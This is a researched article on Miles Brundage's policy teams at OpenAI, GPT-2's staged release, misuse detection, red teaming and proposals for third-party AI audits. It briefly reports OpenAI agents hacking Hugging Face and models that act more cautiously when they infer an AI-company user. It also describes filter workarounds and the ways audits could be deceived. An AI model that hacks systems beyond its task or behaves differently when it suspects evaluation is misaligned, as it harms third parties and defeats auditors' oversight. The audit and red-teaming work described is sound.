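# Miles Brundage's policy research and AGI Readiness teams at OpenAI, 2018–2024

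## The team, its people and its purpose

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2018 to October 2024. For much of that time he led a group that studied how OpenAI and the rest of the world should release, check and govern increasingly powerful AI systems. The group was called Policy Research and later AGI Readiness. OpenAI split it up when he left.

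OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and its stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage called the term overloaded because it suggests a single line that AI either has or hasn't crossed. He used "ready for AGI" in a more gradual sense, to mean being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He considered OpenAI's readiness and the world's separately, and included the ability to regulate OpenAI in the world's readiness. A related term, frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-3 was frontier AI in 2020 but is now far less capable than the models the term describes.

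### From energy policy to AI

Brundage studied political science at George Washington University and then spent two years at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for funding speculative energy research. His doctorate, at Arizona State University, was in Human and Social Dimensions of Science and Technology. He described the field in a podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *A.I. Policy at OpenAI* (2022), as interdisciplinary social science about how science works as an institution, including how researchers decide what is worth funding and how to publish it. His dissertation proposed a framework for thinking about AI policy as it stood around 2018. According to his own biography, he completed the doctorate in 2019, when he was already at OpenAI. From 2016 to 2018 he was also a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed centre that studied large-scale risks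 to humanity.

He made his name with "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a February 2018 report on which he was a lead author. It set out scenarios in which criminals, states and others use AI to cause harm over the following five to ten years, and Brundage recalls that it drew a lot of criticism. Four years later, he told SuperDataScience that the report had discussed faked voices, which criminals had since used to get into bank accounts and order wire transfers, but that he and his co-authors had badly underestimated how fast machines would learn to write. With hindsight, he said, he would have put far more weight on that. Within a year of the report, OpenAI had to make decisions about machine-written text, when it announced the language model GPT-2 and at first held back the full version.

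### Three roles and at least three team names

Brundage held three posts at OpenAI: research scientist on the Policy team, then Head of Policy Research, then Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. He has published the order but not the dates of the changes. Podcast listings from those years narrow them down:

- April 2018: still at Oxford and a doctoral candidate, according to Y Combinator's *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018).
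- November 2018: on OpenAI's Policy team, according to the journalist Craig S. Smith (2018), who had recorded an interview with him while he was still at Oxford.
- June 2020: no title beyond the one he joined with, in Gradient Dissent's *Societal Impacts of AI with Miles Brundage* (2020).
- November 2021: Head of Policy Research, in The Gradient's *Miles Brundage on AI Misuse and Trustworthy AI* (2021).

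Brundage joined OpenAI between late April and early November 2018, and probably took over Policy Research between mid-2020 and late 2021. Jack Clark, who ran the Policy team as OpenAI's Policy Director, left during that second period. He went on to co-found the rival company Anthropic, according to his profile from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Clark's departure may have opened the way for Brundage's promotion, but that is a guess based on the timing.

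The change to AGI Readiness is harder to date. The best source is Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI for about four years and discussed it at length in a 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. Adler joined what he calls the "governance team" after working on the release of GPT-4, and says it later became AGI Readiness under Brundage. While the team still had its old name, he also worked on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI first published that framework in December 2023, so the team probably took its new name in 2024 and would have had it for less than a year.

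### What policy research meant

In an undated job advertisement, OpenAI said the Policy Research team's job was to understand the company's present and potential impact on the world and use that understanding to recommend the best policies "at OpenAI and elsewhere". The company defined policies broadly, to include laws, safety requirements and industry norms. In 2022 Brundage described the team as an internal think tank. It investigated how people might misuse a model or be harmed by it accidentally, and what might prevent this, such as better training data, further training on human feedback, content filters or rules for customers. The findings went to the people who set OpenAI's product rules and to those who talked to governments.

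By 2022 OpenAI had a public policy team, separate from Brundage's, that did most of the talking to governments. The division was less clear in the early days, when Clark, Brundage and the philosopher Amanda Askell all sat on one Policy team. In a joint interview on the day of the GPT-2 announcement in February 2019, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, Clark said he spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers. Askell and Brundage produced most of the underlying research and met officials only occasionally. Clark contrasted this with the usual corporate practice, in which a lobbyist or former politician who knows little about the technology relays messages from engineers who know little about government. OpenAI's approach was still influence on behalf of a company and not disinterested, though policy researchers are at least supposed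 to start from a question rather than, as lobbyists do, from the position a client wants.

Technical alignment researchers work on the model itself, so that it does what people ask and doesn't deceive them. Policy, as Brundage explained it to SuperDataScience, instead combines what is known about a model's capabilities with a view about what is right, and turns the two into binding practice, such as a product rule or a law. He admitted that this distinction was somewhat arbitrary, and OpenAI's hiring supports him. The advertisement with the two tasks was for a machine learning researcher in Policy Research, at $200,000 to $370,000 a year, but the job was what would ordinarily be called technical safety work: looking for ways to test models for dangerous abilities and to intervene in their training.

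Two other OpenAI teams, Superalignment and Preparedness, had names that are easy to confuse with AGI Readiness. Superalignment, set up in 2023 and disbanded in May 2024, did technical research on how to keep control of AI systems smarter than people. Preparedness still exists. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, a recruitment page from 2026, divides the team's work into measuring what frontier models can do, keeping safeguards adequate to extreme threats, and coordination. AGI Readiness worked on what would remain to be solved if both teams succeeded. Adler described this to The Cognitive Revolution as the question of what it would take, if OpenAI or a competitor built AGI, for everyone to benefit, for people to be able to govern it, and for society to avoid destabilising shocks. His interviewer, who follows OpenAI closely, confused Preparedness with AGI Readiness on air and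 said the arrangement was opaque from outside.

Brundage says his teams' main achievements include starting OpenAI's external red teaming programme and driving its first several system cards. In external red teaming, outside experts look for a model's harmful behaviours before its release. A system card is a report that a company publishes with a model, describing its risks, the tests done and the safeguards applied.

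### Who worked there and on what

Brundage wrote on leaving that he had managed dozens of people over the years, but that total doesn't show how many worked for him at any one time. OpenAI's job advertisements mention several smaller groups within Policy Research, including Trustworthy AI and Deployment Planning. Husan Chahal, a researcher on its geopolitics team, said the work informed both OpenAI and the outside bodies that have to deal with advanced AI. In its advertisement for a *Policy Research Scientist, Geopolitics*, OpenAI promised the successful candidate a remit to publish and the freedom to work with outside scholars. One of the advertisement's sample questions was what AGI developers could learn from the regimes that limit the spread of nuclear and other weapons.

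Adler and Rosie Campbell led the work on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful. In one common design, some people have the model and others have only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and evaluators compare how far each group gets with a hazardous task. Adler's team also tested whether AI systems could do useful AI research. It released many of its tests for anyone to use, according to *Steven Adler*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Adler considers getting the field to take up such evaluations one of the team's successes. He also thinks the evaluations don't go far enough, because nobody has put in place a good plan for what happens when a model turns out to be very capable at the dangerous tasks.

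Girish Sastry worked on forecasting, security policy and the governance of computing power ("compute"). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) examined compute as a means of governing AI. A government can detect large stocks of advanced chips, count them and restrict who gets them, and only a handful of companies can make them. This makes chips easier to control than software and data, which are easy to copy and hard to trace. Brundage was one of the paper's nineteen authors.

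Pamela Mishkin, who had studied computer science and technology policy and done economic research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led the Economic Research sub-team. *Researcher, Economic Impacts*, an undated OpenAI advertisement for a post on Policy Research, listed duties that included forecasting AI's effects on the economy, running experiments on how it affects job satisfaction and skills, and studying whether the speed, order and pricing of OpenAI's releases could reduce the risk of inequality. Shortly before AGI Readiness ended, the sub-team moved out of it to work under Ronnie Chatterji, whom OpenAI (2024) announced as its first Chief Economist on 22 October.

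Adler's later work on personhood credentials is the clearest example of what "readiness" meant in practice. It prepares for a world in which people misuse capable models, rather than making the models safer. The worry is that AI agents will soon be able to do nearly everything online that a person can, including passing the tests that websites use to keep bots out. A personhood credential would let someone prove that they are a real person without revealing which one. Adler's example uses the signed chip found in many passports. An issuer could check the government's signature with a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof, then issue a credential that certifies only that the holder has a valid US passport. He wants many competing issuers so that nobody has to trust one government or company, but he concedes that a person with five credentials could run five convincing bots.

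As Senior Advisor, Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board, and could tell them where he thought the company fell short. Nothing in his account of the job suggests that he could make them act on his advice.

### The company around the team

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory (Brundage stayed up all night writing down what he thought the announcement meant), and it was still small when it began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. Adler remembers about 180 staff when he joined that December, some 30 of them on the team that turned research into products. By October 2024 the company had just raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion (Fortune, 2024). The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and its safety committee also oversees the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC. Growth brought rivals, who affected decisions close to the team's work. Adler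 recalls that when another developer allowed some use of its models without a particular guardrail, this influenced OpenAI's decision about whether to do the same. He feared a race to the bottom, in which each company reasons that lowering its own standards adds little risk because a competitor has already done so.

### What an outsider can know

The documents that OpenAI published with its models are the firmest evidence about the team. They are dated, and a reader can compare what the company promised with how the models later behaved. They are much weaker evidence of who deserves credit. A system card is good evidence that testing took place, but it seldom shows who insisted on it or whether it would have happened anyway. IFP's *Miles Brundage*, a profile from a think tank where he is a fellow, repeats the claim that his team developed the red teaming programme. Such profiles usually rely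 on information from their subjects, so this one is hardly independent confirmation.

Written proposals, such as the 2020 report on how outsiders could verify AI companies' claims, show what their authors thought and when. If a company or legislature later does something similar, the proposal is one of several possible causes. Many of the papers also had outside co-authors, so the ideas weren't the team's alone. OpenAI reviewed what its staff published, under policies Brundage helped write, so a criticism missing from the team's papers may still have reached the board.

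Almost all the evidence about what happened inside OpenAI comes from people who were there, and they have reputations to protect. Brundage conceded in his farewell essay that working at OpenAI had surely biased him to some extent. Former employees and the company can also disagree about public events. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Brundage accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" about its handling of GPT-2's release in the company's blog post on its approach to safety. That dispute doesn't depend on memory, because OpenAI explained its reasons in writing at the time of the release.

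## What model releases showed about publication and misuse

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening sentence, it could write a page or more of fairly coherent prose, although it sometimes described fires burning under water. In its announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others, produce abusive or faked social media posts, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), compared with 1.5 billion in the full model. It also withheld the training data and code.

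Brundage and his six co-authors wrote that some other researchers could already reproduce the model. They said holding it back would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss publication norms, the shared expectations about which AI results and models to publish, when and to whom. They called the decision an experiment and said they weren't sure it was right.

In the February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months and did not commit to releasing the larger versions. An update that May, with Brundage as its first-listed author, introduced the plan for a staged release, in which a developer publishes successively larger versions of a model and studies the effects between releases. The whole process took nine months. The last column of the table gives readers' average rating of news stories that each version generated.

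| Release (2019) | Parameters | Published with it | Credibility (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Announcement and technical paper | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | First report on the release and a model-sharing agreement | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report | 6.91 |

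### Whether readers believed the stories

OpenAI gave researchers at four institutions access to the larger versions before releasing them, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, partners had to send OpenAI a manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, an academic survey from 2021, proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, so that outside auditors needn't fear losing it if they publish unflattering findings.

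The Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps and the programmer Miles McCain studied whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. Brundage co-authored the published version, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), which disclosed that Kreps paid for the work from her own research funds and that OpenAI provided early access under a non-disclosure agreement. The data are public, so others can check the analysis.

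In the first experiment, the researchers gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and let it write the rest. They then discarded the worst results, as a propagandist with time to spare would. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* lists bad grammar, factual errors and wandering off the subject as reasons for discarding a story. About 500 people per model size took part through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In one group, 72% of readers found the machine-written stories credible, compared with 83% for the real article, according to OpenAI's August update.

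A later experiment used no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to get the scores in the table. The 355-million-parameter version scored significantly lower than the other two, but the difference between the two largest could have been chance. Some readers suspected fake news, but none wrote that they thought a machine was the author, including one who had read that the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars.

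OpenAI treated the small gain in credibility score from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model, but it is a weaker reason than it looks. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become statistically significant with more readers. The full model's best stories were also better, with 19 of its 200 readers giving top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the next version down, and someone producing propaganda can choose the best stories. Comparing the two versions also takes the August release as given. In the post announcing that release, OpenAI said the Cornell results had made it more cautious about releasing language models. Its posts listed factors to weigh but set no credibility score that would have stopped a release.

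Kreps and colleagues found, however, that reading the machine-written articles did little to change people's views on foreign policy, and that party loyalties affected which stories people found credible. These findings make GPT-2 look less dangerous as a means of changing minds, but they are little help in judging the risk of spam or of forums being flooded with text.

### Detection and the search for misuse

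Releasing GPT-2 would be less risky if software could reliably recognise its writing. OpenAI's first detector used the frequency of words and word pairs. On an even mix of human and machine texts, it was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. Those figures rose to 97% and 93% when GPT-2 chose only from the 40 most likely next words, because the resulting text was less varied. By November, OpenAI had a detector built on another language model, RoBERTa, that was right about 95% of the time on the full GPT-2.

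Accuracy of 95% is far too low for automatic use. Suppose one post in a hundred on a website is machine-written and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds. In a million posts, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written ones but wrongly flag 49,500 written by people, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI estimated in August that a practical system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. It recommended combining detectors with human judgement and with metadata, such as how quickly an account posts.

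Adapting a model can also make its text harder to detect. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist texts. Each copy picked up the vocabulary and arguments of its sources, and an existing detector for machine-written news recognised only a small share of the output. The researchers showed that extremists could use GPT-2 for propaganda, but did not show that any had done so.

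OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by watching public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues reported some talk of misuse, mostly from people who didn't seem to understand the technology, and it had died down by mid-May. They found no malicious code being shared and no large-scale misuse. They divided potential abusers into three groups, from amateurs to well-funded states, and acknowledged that they could learn very little about states this way.

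### The case against holding it back

Many academics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The company had given a few news outlets a demonstration while withholding the full model from researchers. In an open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, the online magazine The Gradient accused the company of ending "its love affair with open source". The scientific objection to withholding the model was reasonable, because researchers can't fully test claims about a model they can't run, and those without large computing budgets can't build their own. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged the second problem in their recommendations for sharing models privately.

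Some critics thought openness would make people safer. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built GROVER, a fake-news generator. Their paper, "Defending Against Neural Fake News," argued that the best detector of machine-written news is the model that wrote it, so defenders need access to large generators. OpenAI's results partly contradict this, because RoBERTa, which isn't designed to generate text, detected GPT-2's writing better than a similarly sized GPT-2 did. Defenders still needed samples from the large model to train detectors, and OpenAI had published those in May.

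A more serious objection was that others could replicate the model. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model of the same size and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model*, he conceded that his version performed significantly worse than the original. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI said that no one had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size by its August update, so the restraint lasted about six months. By November others had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing its staged release mainly to give the field a full test case.

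The delay did gain time, and several other developers held back large models of their own that year. But staged release works only if the unreleased versions don't leak. Irene Solaiman noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that when Stability AI tried a similar approach with its image generator Stable Diffusion, the model leaked 12 days after people first got access to a hosted version.

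### The argument over GPT-2's history

In March 2025, OpenAI reopened the argument over GPT-2 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It said it had withheld the model because it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise on existing systems by treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI now expected gradual progress and had adopted iterative deployment, in which it released systems, learned from their use and then improved the safeguards.

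Brundage objected that none of the caution over GPT-2 depended on expecting a jump. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that he called the release entirely consistent with iterative deployment and said it foreshadowed that approach, since OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He was more worried that the new account implied OpenAI should treat later concerns as alarmist and "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

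The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of the reasons for the decision better than OpenAI's. The February announcement was about spam, impersonation and fake news, not a sudden arrival of AGI. In it, OpenAI predicted that such concerns would grow over time, which fits gradual progress better than a jump. OpenAI's account still has some basis. It also presented the decision as practice for harder ones later, and some colleagues may have had AGI in mind without writing it down. Brundage's version also slightly oversimplifies events, since OpenAI didn't set out the staged plan until three months after the announcement.

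The two approaches also differ in whether a release can be reversed. Once OpenAI had published GPT-2's parameters, anyone could keep a copy, so the company couldn't undo a stage that went badly. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment for current models, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when the changes between releases are small, which may not be true of OpenAI's.

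It is still hard to settle who was right about GPT-2, because there would be little visible misuse if the model was harmless, the precautions worked, or the people misusing it hid it well. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February 2019. The closest thing to a test is the period after November 2019, when anyone could download the full model and no disaster followed. That counts against the more alarming predictions, though by then people had had nine months' warning. It doesn't show that checking was a mistake, since in February nobody knew how people would use such a model, and finding out meant delaying the full release by nine months.

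### GPT-3 and the misuses OpenAI didn't expect

From June 2020, OpenAI instead gave customers access to GPT-3 through its own servers. They sent text and received the model's reply, so OpenAI could watch how they used the model and cut off their access. The company began with a small group of users, reviewed what they wanted to build, limited how much they could generate and ran trials before allowing riskier uses. Brundage was the first-listed author of *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI's account of the following two years, and Adler and Mishkin were among his co-authors.

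OpenAI had mainly expected political disinformation from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a related model that writes code. It stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, but for a much wider range of purposes than it had expected. It had underestimated uses such as spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had designed its rules and detection systems mainly around the threats it expected, so it probably didn't find these other uses just because it was looking for them. Still, it didn't say how many cases there were of each kind, and it may have missed more propagandists than spammers, because competent propagandists are harder to catch.

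OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. It then tried longer outputs with a few customers and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger. It also admitted that it had been slow to act on some abuses for which it had no clear policy. It had filtered GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it first thought of the model as a research project rather than a product.

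This is good evidence for iterative deployment, at least where mistakes are small enough to correct. The GPT-2 team had spent months on forums and surveys without predicting what customers would do. But the mistakes harm the people who receive the spam or abuse, and they didn't agree to take part.

Disinformation made with language models came later, as the models improved. Researchers who studied a Russian propaganda site found that the range of subjects it covered nearly doubled after it began using AI, PsyPost reported. In their experiment with 880 American adults, articles from before and after the change were about equally credible and persuasive. In May 2024, OpenAI said it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its models, and that none appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. The team was right in 2019 that propagandists would use language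 models to produce more material at lower cost. So far there is less evidence for the fear that machine-written propaganda would be unusually persuasive.

OpenAI still learns about failures through use, and sometimes its own staff find them before the public does. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff a model trained for long tasks, which failed in ways that existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

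### Red teaming and the first system cards

The GPT-2 project included early versions of two practices that Brundage's group later developed. Outside partners looked for harmful uses before the full release, and OpenAI published a model card, a short document describing the model's biases and limits. OpenAI expanded both practices for DALL-E 2, an image generator. It began recruiting outside experts to test the system in February 2022 and published its first system card that April. Brundage, Mishkin and Sastry were among the card's authors.

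The DALL·E 2 system card described safeguards and ways around them. For example, a filter that blocks requests for blood won't stop someone who asks for a pool of ketchup. In its own checks, OpenAI also found that removing sexual images from the training data had made the model generate fewer pictures of women in general, so the company adjusted its training data filter.

For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited more than 50 specialists in fields including cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. They began work in August 2022, around the time the model finished training, and tried to make early versions give dangerous or false answers. They found that the early version would explain how to make dangerous chemicals, so OpenAI collected extra training data to teach the model to refuse before its public release. The system card, published in March 2023, showed answers from the early and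 final versions side by side. Readers could see that some answers had improved, but not how many failures the testers had missed. OpenAI also noted that taking part didn't mean the testers endorsed its release plans.

The same card shows how much harder it was to influence the timing of a release. OpenAI had asked expert forecasters how launching GPT-4 might intensify competition between AI companies. On the day it launched the model, OpenAI reported that the forecasters' work suggested waiting another six months and announcing it more quietly would reduce that risk.

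## Proposals for checking what AI companies say

### Why careful companies might cut corners

OpenAI had worried about competition between AI companies long before it launched GPT-4. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked why companies might neglect safety even if they would all prefer to be careful. Careful development takes time and money. If being first to market is valuable, a company that spends less on safety gains an advantage, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. The companies end up in much the same positions relative to each other, but with riskier systems. Drug companies also race to market, but regulation, liability and their customers' expectations limit how far they can cut back on safety. AI companies had few such constraints in 2019.

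The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from the paper. Companies A and B each choose whether to be careful. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A cuts corners** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both companies do best if both are careful, but A has to choose without knowing what B will do. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, being careful is worth 10p to A, and cutting corners is worth 8p + 4(1 − p). Being careful is better only if p is above two-thirds. If A thinks the chances are even, being careful is worth 5 and cutting corners 6, so A cuts corners. B reasons the same way. If B can prove that it is testing its models as promised, and this raises p to 0.9, being careful is worth 9 to A and cutting corners 7.6. A then does better by being careful, even though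 neither company's motives have changed.

Trust isn't enough if the payoff for cutting corners against a careful rival is 12 rather than 8, because A then does better by cutting corners whatever B does. In that case, a check helps only if companies lose something by failing it. Suppose inspectors would expose any company that cut corners, and it would lose 5 in fines and lost customers. The payoff for cutting corners would then be 7 against a careful rival and −1 against a careless one, compared with 10 and 0 for being careful.

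Askell and colleagues gave the general version of this condition and noted that cooperation is easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly. They also admitted that their model was too simple because, for example, they assumed that each company can see what the other is doing. In practice, a company may not know whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

### Ten ways to make a claim checkable

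Brundage was the first-listed author of a long report on that problem, "Toward Trustworthy AI Development: Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims", published in April 2020. It had nearly 60 authors from some 30 organisations. Many AI companies had published ethical principles by then, but outsiders had little means of testing whether they followed them. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" urged companies to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that outsiders can check against evidence. For example, an outsider with the right records can check a claim that a company didn't train a model on its customers' messages, but not a general promise to respect privacy.

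The report proposed ten mechanisms. Four were institutional: third-party audits, red teaming, bounties for finding bias and safety flaws, and sharing information about AI incidents. To run a bounty, a company announces which system and harms it covers and how much it will pay. Outsiders report flaws privately. The company reproduces each flaw, judges its severity, pays the finder and fixes the problem, and the finder can publish after an agreed delay. Twitter held a bounty contest in 2021 for bias in its image-cropping software, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since offered money to people who can get past their models' safeguards. The AI Incident Database has collected reports of AI failures since 2020, and a 2025 California law, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Audits have spread more slowly. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage,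 Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors, but Meta hadn't signed it.

The three software mechanisms were audit trails, interpretability research (the study of how models reach their outputs) and machine learning techniques that protect private data. To create an audit trail, a company logs the data it uses, each change to the model and each test result during development. After release, it logs which version produced which output. If the system causes an accident, an investigator can trace the harmful output to the version that produced it and check whether the company ran the tests it described before approving that version. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, have large interpretability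 teams.

The hardware proposals were secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and more computing power for academics to test companies' claims. A secure chip contains an enclave, an area that even the machine's owner can't look into. A company loads its encrypted model and an auditor loads an encrypted test. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a built-in key, so both sides can confirm that it is the program they agreed on. The chip then releases only the result, without giving the auditor a copy of the model or showing the company the questions, which it could otherwise train the model to pass. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use. The US government began a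 pilot programme in 2024 to give academics more computing power.

Companies have most readily adopted the mechanisms they can start and stop themselves, such as red teaming and bounties. Mechanisms that would let an outsider catch a company lying are mostly still being piloted. The report doesn't account for all of this adoption, since software firms were already paying bug bounties and governments were already requiring financial audits.

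Brundage and his colleagues extended these ideas in three later papers with other authors. "Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) argued that self-regulation wouldn't be enough for the most capable models and that governments needed safety standards, reporting requirements and powers to enforce them. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" (2023) covered AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. It mainly argued that developers, the businesses deploying agents and users each need agreed responsibilities, so that a person or organisation is always accountable for the harm an agent does. The 2024 paper on computing power argued for governing AI through chips, but also warned that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

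### AVERI and its levels of assurance

Since leaving OpenAI, Brundage has focused on third-party audits. In 2025 he cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit that launched publicly in January 2026. It is mainly a think tank, but it also plans to try some audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage traced the idea to the 2020 report and its argument about AI races. Gillian Hadfield, his co-author in 2019, is an adviser.

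Brundage argues that companies shouldn't "check their own homework" on safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a developer has to judge whether a model is safe while trying to release it quickly, which can put pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or approve the model early. Companies also write most of the rules, because existing laws generally require them to have safety policies but specify little about what those policies should contain. An auditor who checked a company only against its own policy could praise it for following a weak one, so the paper also calls for checks against regulations and the industry's best practices.

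The 48 authors include Sastry and Adler from Brundage's old team and Cullen O'Keefe, who also worked on policy at OpenAI. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how far readers can trust an audit. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Main access | What could escape the auditor | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
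| AAL-2 | Months | Internal records, samples of logs and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud and problems in areas not sampled | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and any part of the company | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Unknown methods of evasion or compromised chip supplies | Several million dollars a year |

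Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to have done one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. The higher levels cover the whole company because an auditor who assesses one product correctly can still misjudge the overall danger. For example, a company's public chatbot might be well protected while its staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards.

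A company that wants to deceive an auditor may only need to leave something out. One way to detect an omission is to account for the company's computing power. An auditor would measure how much computing the company's chips had done and subtract what its declared training runs and services had used. A large remainder could be a hidden training run. This wouldn't catch an employee leaving with a model on a USB stick, so the proposals also include rewards for whistleblowers. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would be expected to assume the worst.

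Honest companies can also pass on misleading results, because a model's behaviour can mislead its testers. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, found models were slightly more cautious when they inferred that the user worked for an AI company. The written reasoning of some older models showed that they had recognised the person. Newer models' reasoning no longer shows this, so the problem is harder to detect.

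AVERI's independence depends partly on its funding. Its donors include several foundations, individual investors and some current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. No donor provides a majority of its money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models. Brundage disclosed all this at the launch but announced no rule on whether AVERI would take money from developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* is stricter about auditors. It says their pay must not depend on their findings, lead auditors must not own shares in the company they audit, and audit firms should avoid relying heavily on one client. AI Underwriting Company, an AVERI donor that employs two of the paper's authors, has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account, so it may benefit commercially if audits become common.

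### Cost, secrecy and dependence on access

The estimated prices are small for a leading AI company but could stop a start-up from launching a product. They may also be too low. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on API credits alone when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, and METR used AI to help read them. Brundage and colleagues hope that automation will make audits cheaper, but auditors then have to check their AI assistants' work too. Expert staff are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI, and suggest training academics to do more of this work.

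Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret, since a leaked model could help criminals as well as competitors. Other industries protect such information with confidentiality agreements, company laptops for visiting auditors and sealed rooms for reading sensitive documents. These methods would probably be enough for AAL-1 and much of AAL-2. The higher levels need better technology, and the secure-chip pilot is still far from testing a full-size commercial model.

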